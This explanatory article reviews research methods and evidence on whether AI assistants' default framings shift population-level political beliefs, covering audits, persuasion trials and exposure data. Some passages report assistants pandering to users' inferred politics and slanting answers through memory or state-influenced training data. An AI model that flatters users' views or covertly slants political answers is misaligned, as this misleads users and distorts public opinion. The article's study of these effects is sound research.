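# How to tell whether AI assistants' default framings change what populations believe

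## What the claim means and what evidence for it must show

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about politics, history and public policy for very large numbers of people. No answer on a contested subject can include everything, so each one involves choices of wording, order and facts. Social scientists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether those choices, repeated over millions of conversations, change what a whole society believes. Several experiments have found that an answer can change the beliefs of the person who reads it. The claim that a whole society's beliefs change as a result is separate and needs different evidence.

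In the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, about 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. One assistant's summary might mostly cover the shipyard workers' pay and the kitchens where strikers cooked for the city, while another's might mostly cover the mayor's threats and the fear of revolution. Every sentence in both may be true, but readers who had never heard of the strike could still form different views on whether such strikes are justified, depending on which summary they read.

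*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 1,912 Americans, who read about the strike and about the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Some read text from Wikipedia, and others read summaries that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote without any political instruction. Two further groups read versions to which the researchers had given a liberal or a conservative slant. All the texts were accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related current issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the uninstructed AI summaries.

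That gap is about 0.14 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of answers in a sample. The effect is small and comes from two events and one model, and the researchers could not detect it among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The case is still relevant because nobody had asked the model for a slant.

### Default framing and its neighbours

Default framing is the wording, emphasis and selection of facts an assistant uses when the user has not asked for a particular slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists forms a slant can take. An answer can give one side's arguments more space, or put an awkward fact in the middle of a paragraph, where few readers will notice it. It can make an achievement seem smaller by setting it next to something trivial. It can describe a strike through one family that ran out of milk, which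 tends to make readers blame individuals, or through wages and prices across the city, which tends to draw their attention to the system.

Most experiments on AI and opinion study instructed persuasion, where someone tells the model to argue for a position, rather than default framing. Shu and colleagues call the result of such instructions "prompting bias" and the lean of an uninstructed answer "latent bias". A developer may introduce latent bias deliberately, or accidentally during training, but the reader sees the same text either way. Framing is also a separate problem from false information. A fact-checker can correct a wrong date or an invented quotation, but would find no errors in two accurate summaries of the Seattle strike that frame it differently.

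Older research on mass media distinguishes framing from agenda-setting, which is the tendency of audiences to think an issue is important because the media cover it a lot. In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) explain that agenda-setting concerns whether people think about an issue, and framing concerns how they think about it. A newspaper does both, but an assistant's user normally picks the topic, so framing is the main interest when studying assistants.

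Scheufele and Tewksbury would probably object to the definition above because it includes the selection of facts. They complain that many studies compare texts with different contents, such as one about an issue's financial risks and one about its social consequences, and call the difference framing. They argue that such a broad definition would cover most of persuasion. The complaint is fair, but the broad definition suits assistants because their users receive the wording and the selected facts together. Under this definition, though, a study that finds an effect may not show whether the wording or the facts produced it.

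### What it would mean for a population to shift

A population-level shift is a change in the distribution of beliefs across a whole population, including non-users, compared with what it would have been under another default. The spread of beliefs can change as well as the average. In the strike experiment, the deliberately liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by nearly the same amount, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. A default with that effect would shift the whole population but leave people as far apart as before. The conservative summaries mainly moved readers who were already conservative, by 0.17 points, and left liberals about where they were, so a default with that effect would widen the spread. A default that drew everyone towards the middle would narrow the spread, perhaps without changing the average, in which case polls that reported only averages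 would not show the change.

A wider spread of beliefs doesn't necessarily mean a more hostile public, either. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants judged factual claims before and after reading an AI's answer, which was always correct. The share of correct judgements rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, and beliefs clustered more at the two ends of the scale as participants became more certain, on the whole with good reason.

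### The links in the chain

A default framing can shift a population's beliefs only if it leans the same way across many conversations and people both see it and accept it. Random variation between answers will largely cancel out, and if an assistant adapts its emphasis to each user's politics, the average belief may stay the same while beliefs spread further apart. Having the app on a phone does not count as exposure. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, stress that persuasion outside the laboratory requires people to receive a message and accept it, and that survey experiments guarantee the first step. Scheufele and Tewksbury suspect that mere exposure may be enough for agenda-setting but is less likely to be enough for framing, so a user who skims an answer for a date may take in none of its slant.

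The effect also has to last. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), a press release on the strike study, Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound in somebody who often uses chatbots to look up facts. The effects could also fade by the next morning, and an experiment that measures opinions straight after the reading cannot show which happens.

Finally, other influences on a person must not cancel the effect. The reader of the strike summary may also read a union newspaper, have a brother-in-law who owns a factory, and use a second assistant with the opposite lean. Other people can also strengthen an effect. In the network simulations in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), they multiplied an AI's one-off influence by up to 8.9.

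The claim is true only if every link in this chain holds, so strong evidence for one link does not establish it. An audit, which puts set questions to an assistant and measures its answers, can find a lean but provides no evidence about readers. A persuasion trial randomly assigns people either to talk to an AI or read its text, or to a control group, and then compares their views. It can show that readers accept a framing, but researchers usually give participants the text, so it does not show how often they would have encountered it otherwise.

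### Compared with what?

Every claim about an effect contains a counterfactual, the situation that would have held otherwise, and the size of the effect can depend on which counterfactual is chosen. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report two US survey experiments, on crime rates and on vaccine safety, in which they randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, to use Google Search or to manage without help. The ChatGPT users learned more than the people with no help and about as much as the Google users. ChatGPT therefore had an effect on learning compared with no help, but roughly none compared with Google Search, which people would have used a few years earlier.

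An assistant's effect should usually be compared with the effect of what people would otherwise read, rather than with no information at all. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), who used the same texts as the strike study in *Generating the Past*, chose Wikipedia as their comparison because people consult it, and say they do not regard it or any other source as unbiased. Similarly, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed 2,004 participants a simulated search page with or without an AI summary, and found that attitudes moved towards the summary's stance. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that whether persuasive assistants do the public as a whole good or harm also depends on how their information compares with that of the alternatives.

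Comparing an assistant with Wikipedia or a search page helps show what happens when people switch to assistants, while comparing one default framing with another shows what the framing does. The second comparison is the one that matters to anyone deciding how an assistant should answer. The first is harder to interpret because AI text differs from Wikipedia in more than its slant. Karell and colleagues found that their AI summaries had shorter sentences and were easier to read, which might explain some of the tenth-of-a-point difference in the strike experiment. Readers of the two deliberately slanted summaries ended up 0.31 points apart, and style is a less likely explanation for that difference because both summaries came from the same model.

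### How a study isolates the effect

Suppose a small country is debating whether to ban railway strikes. An AI assistant has 200,000 users there, half of the adult population, and its developer has written two default framings for questions about the ban. The passenger default gives more space to stranded passengers, and the worker default gives more space to workers' pay. A computer assigns each user to one of the two at random. This randomisation makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, newspaper reading and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any later difference in opinion that is too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the assignment.

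Three months later, 42% of the passenger group and 41% of the worker group support a ban. This one-point gap is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person was exposed to it. Here it measures what the choice of default did to users as a whole, most of whom never asked about railways. If only a fifth of each group asked, and the assignment made no difference to the rest, the gap within that fifth must be five points (one divided by 0.2). This is the complier effect, the estimated effect on those whose exposure was caused by their assignment, and it measures how strong the framing is once somebody sees it. Velez and colleagues did the same division in a real trial of covert persuasion, where an intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD became a complier effect of 0.068. Across all adults, the effect of the default is half a point,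 provided that non-users' views did not change.

The division by 0.2 assumes that assignment works only through what users themselves read. It also gives little information about what happened inside the conversations. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) imagines an uncivil chatbot talking to two people, a therapist aged 40 and an internet troll aged 22, who will have very different conversations with it. Randomisation identifies the effect of the assignment, but a researcher who then compares people who had long conversations with people who had short ones is again comparing different kinds of people.

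Spillovers are effects that reach people who were not themselves exposed, through conversation, media or shared text. Suppose users with the passenger default argue about the railways at work and persuade some colleagues who have the worker default. Support in the worker group rises to 41.5%, and the measured gap halves, even though the passenger default has now changed more people's views than before. A trial that randomises individuals can therefore understate a population-level shift. Assigning whole towns to one default or the other is one way to reduce this problem.

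Developers seldom run such trials for outsiders, so researchers can instead use a natural experiment, in which a change they did not make reaches some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. Suppose every user starts with the worker default, and the developer then introduces the passenger default in the north, while a contract dispute delays it in the south. Support for the ban rises from 40% to 44% among northern users and from 39% to 42% among southern users. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one, giving an estimated effect of one percentage point. This estimate is right only if support would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both regions, so a rail strike in the north alone would make it unreliable.

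### Why a poll that moves proves little

Someone with only the northern poll would have credited the assistant with four points, three of which came from whatever was also moving the south. Any comparison of public opinion before and after an AI release has this weakness. Unlike in the invented example, people take up a real assistant gradually, so there is no sharp date at which to look for a jump. They also choose whether to use it, so comparing users with non-users does not help much, because the two groups may have differed before either had heard of the product. A flat poll is no more informative, since the assistant and the news may have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

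Records of what people saw are also poor. Metaxa and Engler point out that developers can change a model or its instructions without announcing it, and that researchers cannot find out later how an assistant would have answered a question nobody asked it at the time. An analyst who sees opinion on railway strikes shift may be unable to check whether the default framing leaned the same way, or leaned at all.

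### Learning or distortion

Even if the one point is real, people may have changed their minds because the passenger default taught them something true and relevant. Karell and colleagues found that readers of the uninstructed AI summaries scored 0.48 SD higher on factual questions than readers of Wikipedia, and readers of the slanted summaries also scored higher than the Wikipedia readers, so the texts that nudged opinion also taught readers more. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes a British trial in which people researched political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost the same amount with either tool, even when the researchers had prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive.

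So a population-level shift alone is not evidence of harm. Accuracy scores cannot show whether the shift was harmful, because a question such as whether a strike was justified has no agreed answer to score against. A more promising test would be to show readers the facts that the default framing played down, then ask for their opinion again. If they keep their opinion, it looks like the result of learning, but if they change it, it depended on their not having seen those facts. The recall scores of Karell and colleagues cannot replace this test. They wrote their questions so that a reader of any of the texts could answer them, which made the comparison fair but also means that the scores do not measure what a slanted summary left out.

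## What assistants say by default and how often people see it

Researchers use audits to find out whether an assistant's default answers lean, and which way. The auditor writes a fixed set of questions and asks the assistant each one many times, because an assistant rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. Metaxa and Engler say a reliable result takes between fifteen and twenty-five repeats. The auditor then scores the answers and compares the scores across models, languages or dates.

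Human raters are slow and expensive, so auditors often use a second language model to score the answers, though it may share the leanings of the model being audited. A rater can place each answer on a scale, or compare two answers and pick the one more favourable to, for example, a government. Comparing is easier and doesn't require defining a neutral answer, but it measures only how often one answer is more favourable, not by how much. A model whose Chinese answers were all slightly more favourable than its English ones would score 100%.

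### The same assistant in different languages

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether governments that control their own media also influence AI models by comparing the models' answers in different languages. They chose 37 countries, including Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of a language. They asked two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models about 134 questions per country, in both the national language and English, and had a model judge which answer was more favourable to the country. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable. Where the press was freest, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the national-language answer was somewhat less favourable.

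This result is correlational, as the researchers say. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, and people there might write more warmly about their government for other reasons. Another possible explanation is that English-language writing about those governments is unusually harsh. That is less likely, because the pattern held when the team used Chinese or Spanish for the comparison instead of English.

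To find a mechanism, the team collected about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had either scripted or selected for Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use to train models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the leader or institution. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who left out those sites would still include most of the matching documents.

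OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the team tested the companies' models for memorised text. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive twenty-word phrases from the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the training data included such text, but it doesn't show that the text changed the models' answers.

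Researchers changed the training data themselves in only one of the six studies. They further trained Llama 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download and modify, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news from state-controlled media and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. This is causal evidence, but it comes from a small model that had previously seen little Chinese, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

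The team also compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of unlabelled GPT-3.5 answers that had been translated into one language. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time, as expected by chance, when the questions had nothing to do with China. The same lean appeared when a model judged answers to questions from real ChatGPT users and from Chinese question-and-answer sites. These results show that the default depends on the language of the question. The claim that state media are the reason rests on all the studies together, and Waight and colleagues accept that each study on its own has other possible explanations.

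The models in the paper were old by the time it appeared, so the team repeated three of the studies on newer ones. The correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed far more of the state phrases than the old ones did.

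A slant that depends on the language people use with an assistant could plausibly shift what a whole population believes. Almost everyone in Vietnam who uses an assistant in Vietnamese gets a slant in the same direction, so its effects on different people do not cancel out.

### What the assistant can read

Searching the web before answering can also make an assistant's answers lean politically. In the last week before Japan's general election of February 2026, the political scientists Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki made up 36,300 voter profiles and asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which party each voter should support. According to Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026), all five overwhelmingly directed voters with left-leaning views to the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties hold broadly similar positions on the issues in the test.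 The models did not favor the party in general. When a profile contained no policy views, three of the five often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party, and four seldom recommended the Communists.

Hall and Miyazaki attribute the pattern to copyright. Japan's main news organisations block AI companies from accessing their sites, while people and software can both access the Communist Party's newspaper, *Akahata*, for free. The party's website and newspaper were among the sources the models cited most. These citations suggest that the explanation is right but don't prove it, because a model can cite a page that didn't affect its answer. If the explanation is right, a default could change without any decision by the developer, for example if a few Tokyo newspapers lifted their blocks.

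### Why there may be no single default

Most audits send their questions through an API, an interface that lets a program query a model directly. People using the ChatGPT app get something different, because the app adds OpenAI's own instructions and tools, and a memory of the user's earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how Princeton researchers studied what real users get by running an audit through the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, in the last four days before the November 2026 midterm elections.

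Each participant installed a browser extension that sent political questions to their own ChatGPT account, asking each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Some questions were factual, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stand on corporate corruption, and others were about whom to vote for. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no information about which answers had used memory.

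Two answers to the same question differ a little by chance, so the researchers used that difference as a baseline. The gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 SD (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) larger than the gap between two answers without memory. Answers with memory also moved 0.10 SD towards the participant's own party. Both figures are in standard deviations of the ratings of answers, so they cannot be compared with the 0.14 SD difference in people's opinions in the strike experiment.

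The average is small and the analysis is preliminary, but a few individual answers changed a great deal. ChatGPT gave a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy a balanced answer with memory off, but recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or in the sources cited. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, so a test that only checked for endorsements would have missed nearly all of it.

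*AI Pandering* (2026) reports an effect that looks far larger than Princeton's. Researchers had language models play users with various political outlooks in long conversations with ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's assistant. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the assistant moved towards their starting view in 60–90% of conversations. That figure measures how often answers moved, while Princeton's measures how far. The simulated users also had a whole conversation in which to reveal their outlook, and the effect was strongest for those with extreme views.

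When an assistant personalises its answers, its default framing is more like a rule for turning information about the user into an answer than a fixed text. An audit of a blank account therefore measures an answer that few regular users would see. Switching memory off does not fully remove the personalisation, because the model often still receives the user's name and rough location. An auditor can still find the lean that all users get by averaging answers over a sample of real accounts. The part that follows each user's politics cancels out of that average, so the auditor has to measure it separately. Comparing two defaults then requires testing both on the same users.

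### Answers that nobody kept

Defaults also change over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that sends the same requests to several models week after week. It asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and records when they refuse. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%.

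In August 2025, during the war in Gaza, GPT-4.1 began to refuse more text about Israel. In early September, while Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 began to refuse text about that subject. Its refusals were back to normal a week later. OpenAI had announced neither change. The timing does not prove that the events caused the refusals. An auditor who checked once a month would probably have missed the GPT-5 episode and could easily miss other short ones, such as the change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 that steered it towards one political topic.

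Researchers cannot go back later to see what assistants told people. A search engine's AI summary disappears when the user closes the page, and chat records belong to the company and its users. Asking the same model the same question a year later would not recover the old answer, because that answer also depended on the company's instructions and filters at the time, what the web search found that day, and the user's memory settings. Metaxa and Engler therefore want researchers to keep a continuous record.

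Tracking 421 issues with twenty repeats each, on five assistants and in two languages, would take 84,200 answers a week. Refusals are easier to detect than changes in framing. If an assistant kept answering questions about strikes but moved the workers' pay to the last paragraph, AI Watchman would record no change. To catch that, a monitor would have to score slant every week with the same, unchanged judge, because an update to the judge could look like a change in the answers.

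### How many people ask about politics

Survey estimates of how many people see assistants' default answers vary widely. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% (Pew Research Center) to 40% (National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center).

Much of such a gap can come from the wording. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 2% of Americans said they got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, so the total is 9% or 25% depending on whether "rarely" is counted. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) describes a Gallup poll in which 7% relied on AI for news a great deal or a fair amount, but only 57% said they did not use it for news at all. More people also report using chatbots when asked about politics in general than when asked about an election.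 Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports an April 2026 poll in which about 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% did so at least occasionally.

The 40% still looks high if it refers to chatbots alone. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, so about four in five of those users would have had to ask about an election to reach 40%. The survey's detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2026) show that only 27% of chatbot users used them to get news. More people may have started using chatbots by the autumn, but the 40% probably also includes people who asked a single question or used other kinds of AI.

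Company logs record what people did without relying on their memory. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week well before the election. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

The survey figures are compatible with the 0.51% because they are shares of people, while the 0.51% is a share of conversations. Someone who has 200 conversations in an autumn and asks about a ballot measure in one of them would answer yes to the survey, but only 0.5% of their conversations would be about elections. If every user did this, elections would make up 0.5% of all logged conversations. The share would be the same if one user in a hundred talked about elections in half of their conversations and the rest never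 did. To tell these cases apart, a company would have to publish the share of users who ask about elections as well as the share of conversations.

The logs come from Claude, which only 6% of adults in Pew's survey used, against 44% for ChatGPT, and Claude's users may ask about different things. The share of conversations counted as political also depends on how politics is defined. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data from April and May 2026, put politics at about half a percent of US conversations, less than a tenth of the 5.75%. It used a narrower category, while the larger figure includes academic research on policy and help with government services.

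Exposure also rises around elections. The same analysis estimated that holding a primary election in May raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the earlier share. People were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in contests such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters usually know little about these contests, so a default framing competes with fewer other sources there than in a Senate race.

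People see any one framing much less often than they see political answers in general. If the 5.75% were spread evenly over AI Watchman's 421 issues, each issue would come up in about one conversation in 7,300. Interest is very uneven, so a war or a famous trial would come up many times more often, but most users will never ask about most issues.

### Summaries that nobody asked for

Half of American adults don't use chatbots, but many of them still read AI answers, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 60% of adults said they read these summaries. Another 10% weren't sure whether they did, and people may not notice where a text came from. Assistants' wording also reaches people on social media, through AI-edited posts and Grok's explanations of posts.

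Summaries may therefore be the main way a default framing reaches the public, but researchers have less evidence about them than about chatbots. The 60% figure covers searches of every kind, so it doesn't show how often summaries deal with contested subjects. An audit of a chatbot can't replace an audit of summaries, because the same company's model can answer differently inside a search engine, where it has different instructions and filters.

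### From exposure to belief

Researchers could use audits and logs together to find out how many people saw which lean, but not whether anyone believed it. An audit's score may also not match what a reader notices. Princeton's judges could easily spot differences in emphasis because they read four answers to the same question together, whereas a voter sees one answer and can't tell what another would have put first. That could make a lean more effective, because the reader has no reason to resist it, or it could mean that a difference of a tenth of a point makes no impression. Finding out which is true requires a study that measures what people believe after reading different answers.

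## Experiments with a single conversation or text

Most persuasion trials last a single sitting of ten or twenty minutes, and the AI usually has instructions to change people's minds. They are still useful for studying default framing because they show how much an AI can shift people's beliefs under favourable conditions and which features of its text have the most effect.

### Chatbots told to persuade

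*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest set of trials, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated statements about a political issue from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), discussed the issue with one of 19 models, and then rated the same statements again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. The trials covered 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

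The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 points further towards its side than the control group. OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points, xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 8.6. GPT-4o therefore became 3.2 points more persuasive between the two versions, although the product's name stayed the same. The researchers believe the two versions are about the same size, and attribute the gap to the later stages of training, in which a developer shapes how a model answers.

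Some participants read only a 200-word message written by the AI. GPT-4o's message moved them by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people about 3 points more. The message alone therefore produced most of the effect of a conversation, which matters because many people see AI answers only as summaries above their search results. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained among the people who answered again.

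Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested persuasive AI conversations around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In a commentary on the study quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that a model's knowledge can be unbalanced, so that it spreads inaccuracies unevenly even when told to be truthful. An assistant would draw on the same knowledge when nobody had asked it to persuade. Nature Asia also cautions that effects from controlled experiments may not carry over to real politics.

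### Comparison with campaign advertisements

A ten-point shift on a 100-point scale is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total, the first of which compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. One issue was whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing in favour, some talked to one of four chatbots that argued the same side, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

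The advertisement raised the share of people who supported the immigration policy by 13.5 percentage points. The four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, ranging from 18.8 for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. On the other issue, the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage and raised opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault left the minimum wage advertisement blank, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points from an earlier study, after adjusting for differences between the two samples. Only the immigration result therefore compares people randomly assigned to an advertisement or a chatbot.

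The chatbots' advantage may come partly from the longer time people spent with them. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which takes a few minutes to read, while the video lasted a minute at most. Campaigns can also show advertisements to people who never asked for them, while a chatbot needs people who are willing to talk to it. Still, the effect of one conversation is large. Velez and colleagues also found a large immediate effect from a single openly persuasive conversation, in an experiment that mainly tested covert persuasion over eight weeks.

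### The role of factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive by randomly giving the model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the participant's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to what the researchers knew about the participant added less than half a point.

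The team then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions tested, and for 75% among models with their developers' own training.

This is good evidence that facts persuade, but it doesn't prove that the number of facts is the cause. The researchers randomised the instructions, and an instruction to tell stories changes much more about the model's writing than the number of claims. The participant also affects what the model writes, as *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* points out. For example, someone who argues back may prompt it to give more facts.

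Chen and colleagues tried the same fact-based instruction and found that it did not increase persuasion overall. It made little difference to the Claude and Grok models, may have helped Gemini slightly, and cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Telling a model to use more facts therefore doesn't reliably make it more persuasive, although the facts it uses may still matter.

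The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under the fact-based instruction and 78% of the time under the others. The errors probably weren't what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told a version of Llama, Meta's model, to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

If AI models persuade people largely through facts, an ordinary answer may persuade them too. An assistant asked about rent control can give facts about rents, building and evictions. If it mostly picked facts about evictions, it could change the person's opinion without arguing for anything or making a mistake. None of these trials tested that directly, because the model always argued for a side.

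### Slant without an argument

A study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants, comes closer to default framing, because its AI never argued with anyone. Participants wrote about social issues with a tool that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had slanted those suggestions towards one side. Participants' own views moved towards that side, and most didn't notice the slant. Slanted suggestions can therefore shift people's views without open argument, but the study didn't measure how far commercial writing tools lean when nobody has slanted them.

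The strike experiment by Shu and colleagues is still the closest test of default framing, because one group read AI text written without instructions to take a political slant. For that text, the researchers told GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher. For the slanted versions, they used survey data to give the model liberal or conservative opinions. Each participant read texts from a single source about both the strike and the student protests, and the outcome was their average opinion on issues related to the two events.

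Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries shifted readers by 0.10 points, about half the 0.21-point shift from the deliberately liberal summaries. The conservative summaries moved readers 0.11 points the other way. GPT-4o also tended to frame other events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests and race riots, even when the researchers removed the instruction to write as a historian. They examined only the text of those summaries and didn't test whether they moved readers.

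The comparison with Wikipedia rules out merely reading about a strike as the cause of the gap. But it can't show which text leaned, because the result would look the same whether GPT-4o's summaries leaned left or Wikipedia's leaned right.

The result also needs replication. The researchers detected no effect within any one ideological group, so they ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares the evidence for no effect with the evidence for some effect. It moderately favoured no effect in each group. This conflicts with the positive overall result, because an effect that is zero in all three groups must also be zero on average. The most likely explanation is that the effect is real but too small to detect in a third of the sample, though the overall result could also be due to chance.

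### Effects that all assistants share

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics, such as tax reform or alternative energy, covering 65 policy proposals in total. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with one of six models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers asked the models to be discussion partners and did not give them a side to argue. The other participants talked to a model about travel, as a control for the effect of merely using a chatbot. That alone could have changed people's views, because half of the topics were about chatbots.

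About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. A typical answer moved by 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for US political questions, and by 1.30 for questions about AI. These point changes include movement in either direction and the small inconsistencies that appear whenever people answer the same question twice, so the shift in average opinion was smaller.

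The researchers compared the average shifts with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. The proposals that gained support in those polls also tended to gain support after conversations with an AI. The travel group showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues see this as a sign that the models' influence is broadly desirable, though they accept that an AI may change minds through a different process. Unlike the deliberative polls, the AI conversations did not bring people's views closer together. The spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points, but the researchers couldn't clearly distinguish this from the change in the travel group.

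The six models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed people's views, although participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the other models. The models' effects appeared to differ on one topic, US emissions targets, but one such result among 12 tests could easily be due to chance.

The finding is weaker than it sounds because few people discussed each topic with each model. About 3,070 people discussed policy, or about 43 for each combination of the six models and 12 topics. A comparison of two groups of that size will usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.6 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would help, but probably not enough to detect a difference like the 0.14 SD in the strike experiment. The six models' effects could therefore have differed by enough to matter across a whole country.

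Suppose all six assistants raise support for nuclear power by half a point. The comparison with the travel group would show that talking to an AI about energy changes opinion, but it would not help anyone choose between the assistants. Comparing two of their defaults would show no difference, because both raise support by the same amount.

The figures for persuasive chatbots have the same problem. GPT-4o's 11.8 points are the difference between having a persuasive conversation and having none. They don't show what would happen if OpenAI changed the order of the facts in an ordinary answer.

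Framing could matter even if all six models had identical effects. Hewitt and colleagues cite research finding that different companies' models have similar political biases, so the six may have given similar answers. A default framing that none of the companies uses might have shifted people's beliefs in another direction. To find out, researchers would have to write that alternative and randomly assign some people to it, as Shu and colleagues did with their slanted summaries.

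### Chatbots compared with search engines

AISI's trial of chatbots and search engines found that chatbots increased political knowledge as effectively as internet search. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* describes how 1,147 people researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. The two topics they didn't research served as a comparison. The researchers measured both people's knowledge and how far they agreed with progressive and conservative statements.

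Researching a topic made people more progressive on it, by 0.23 in the units of the statistical model. The estimated difference between chatbots and search engines was only 0.02. Someone who saw only the chatbot group might have attributed the shift to chatbots, when search engines produced it too. But the estimated difference is not very precise. Plausible values ran from −0.12 to 0.16, so the chatbots' effect could have been anywhere from about half as large as the search engines' to about 70% larger.

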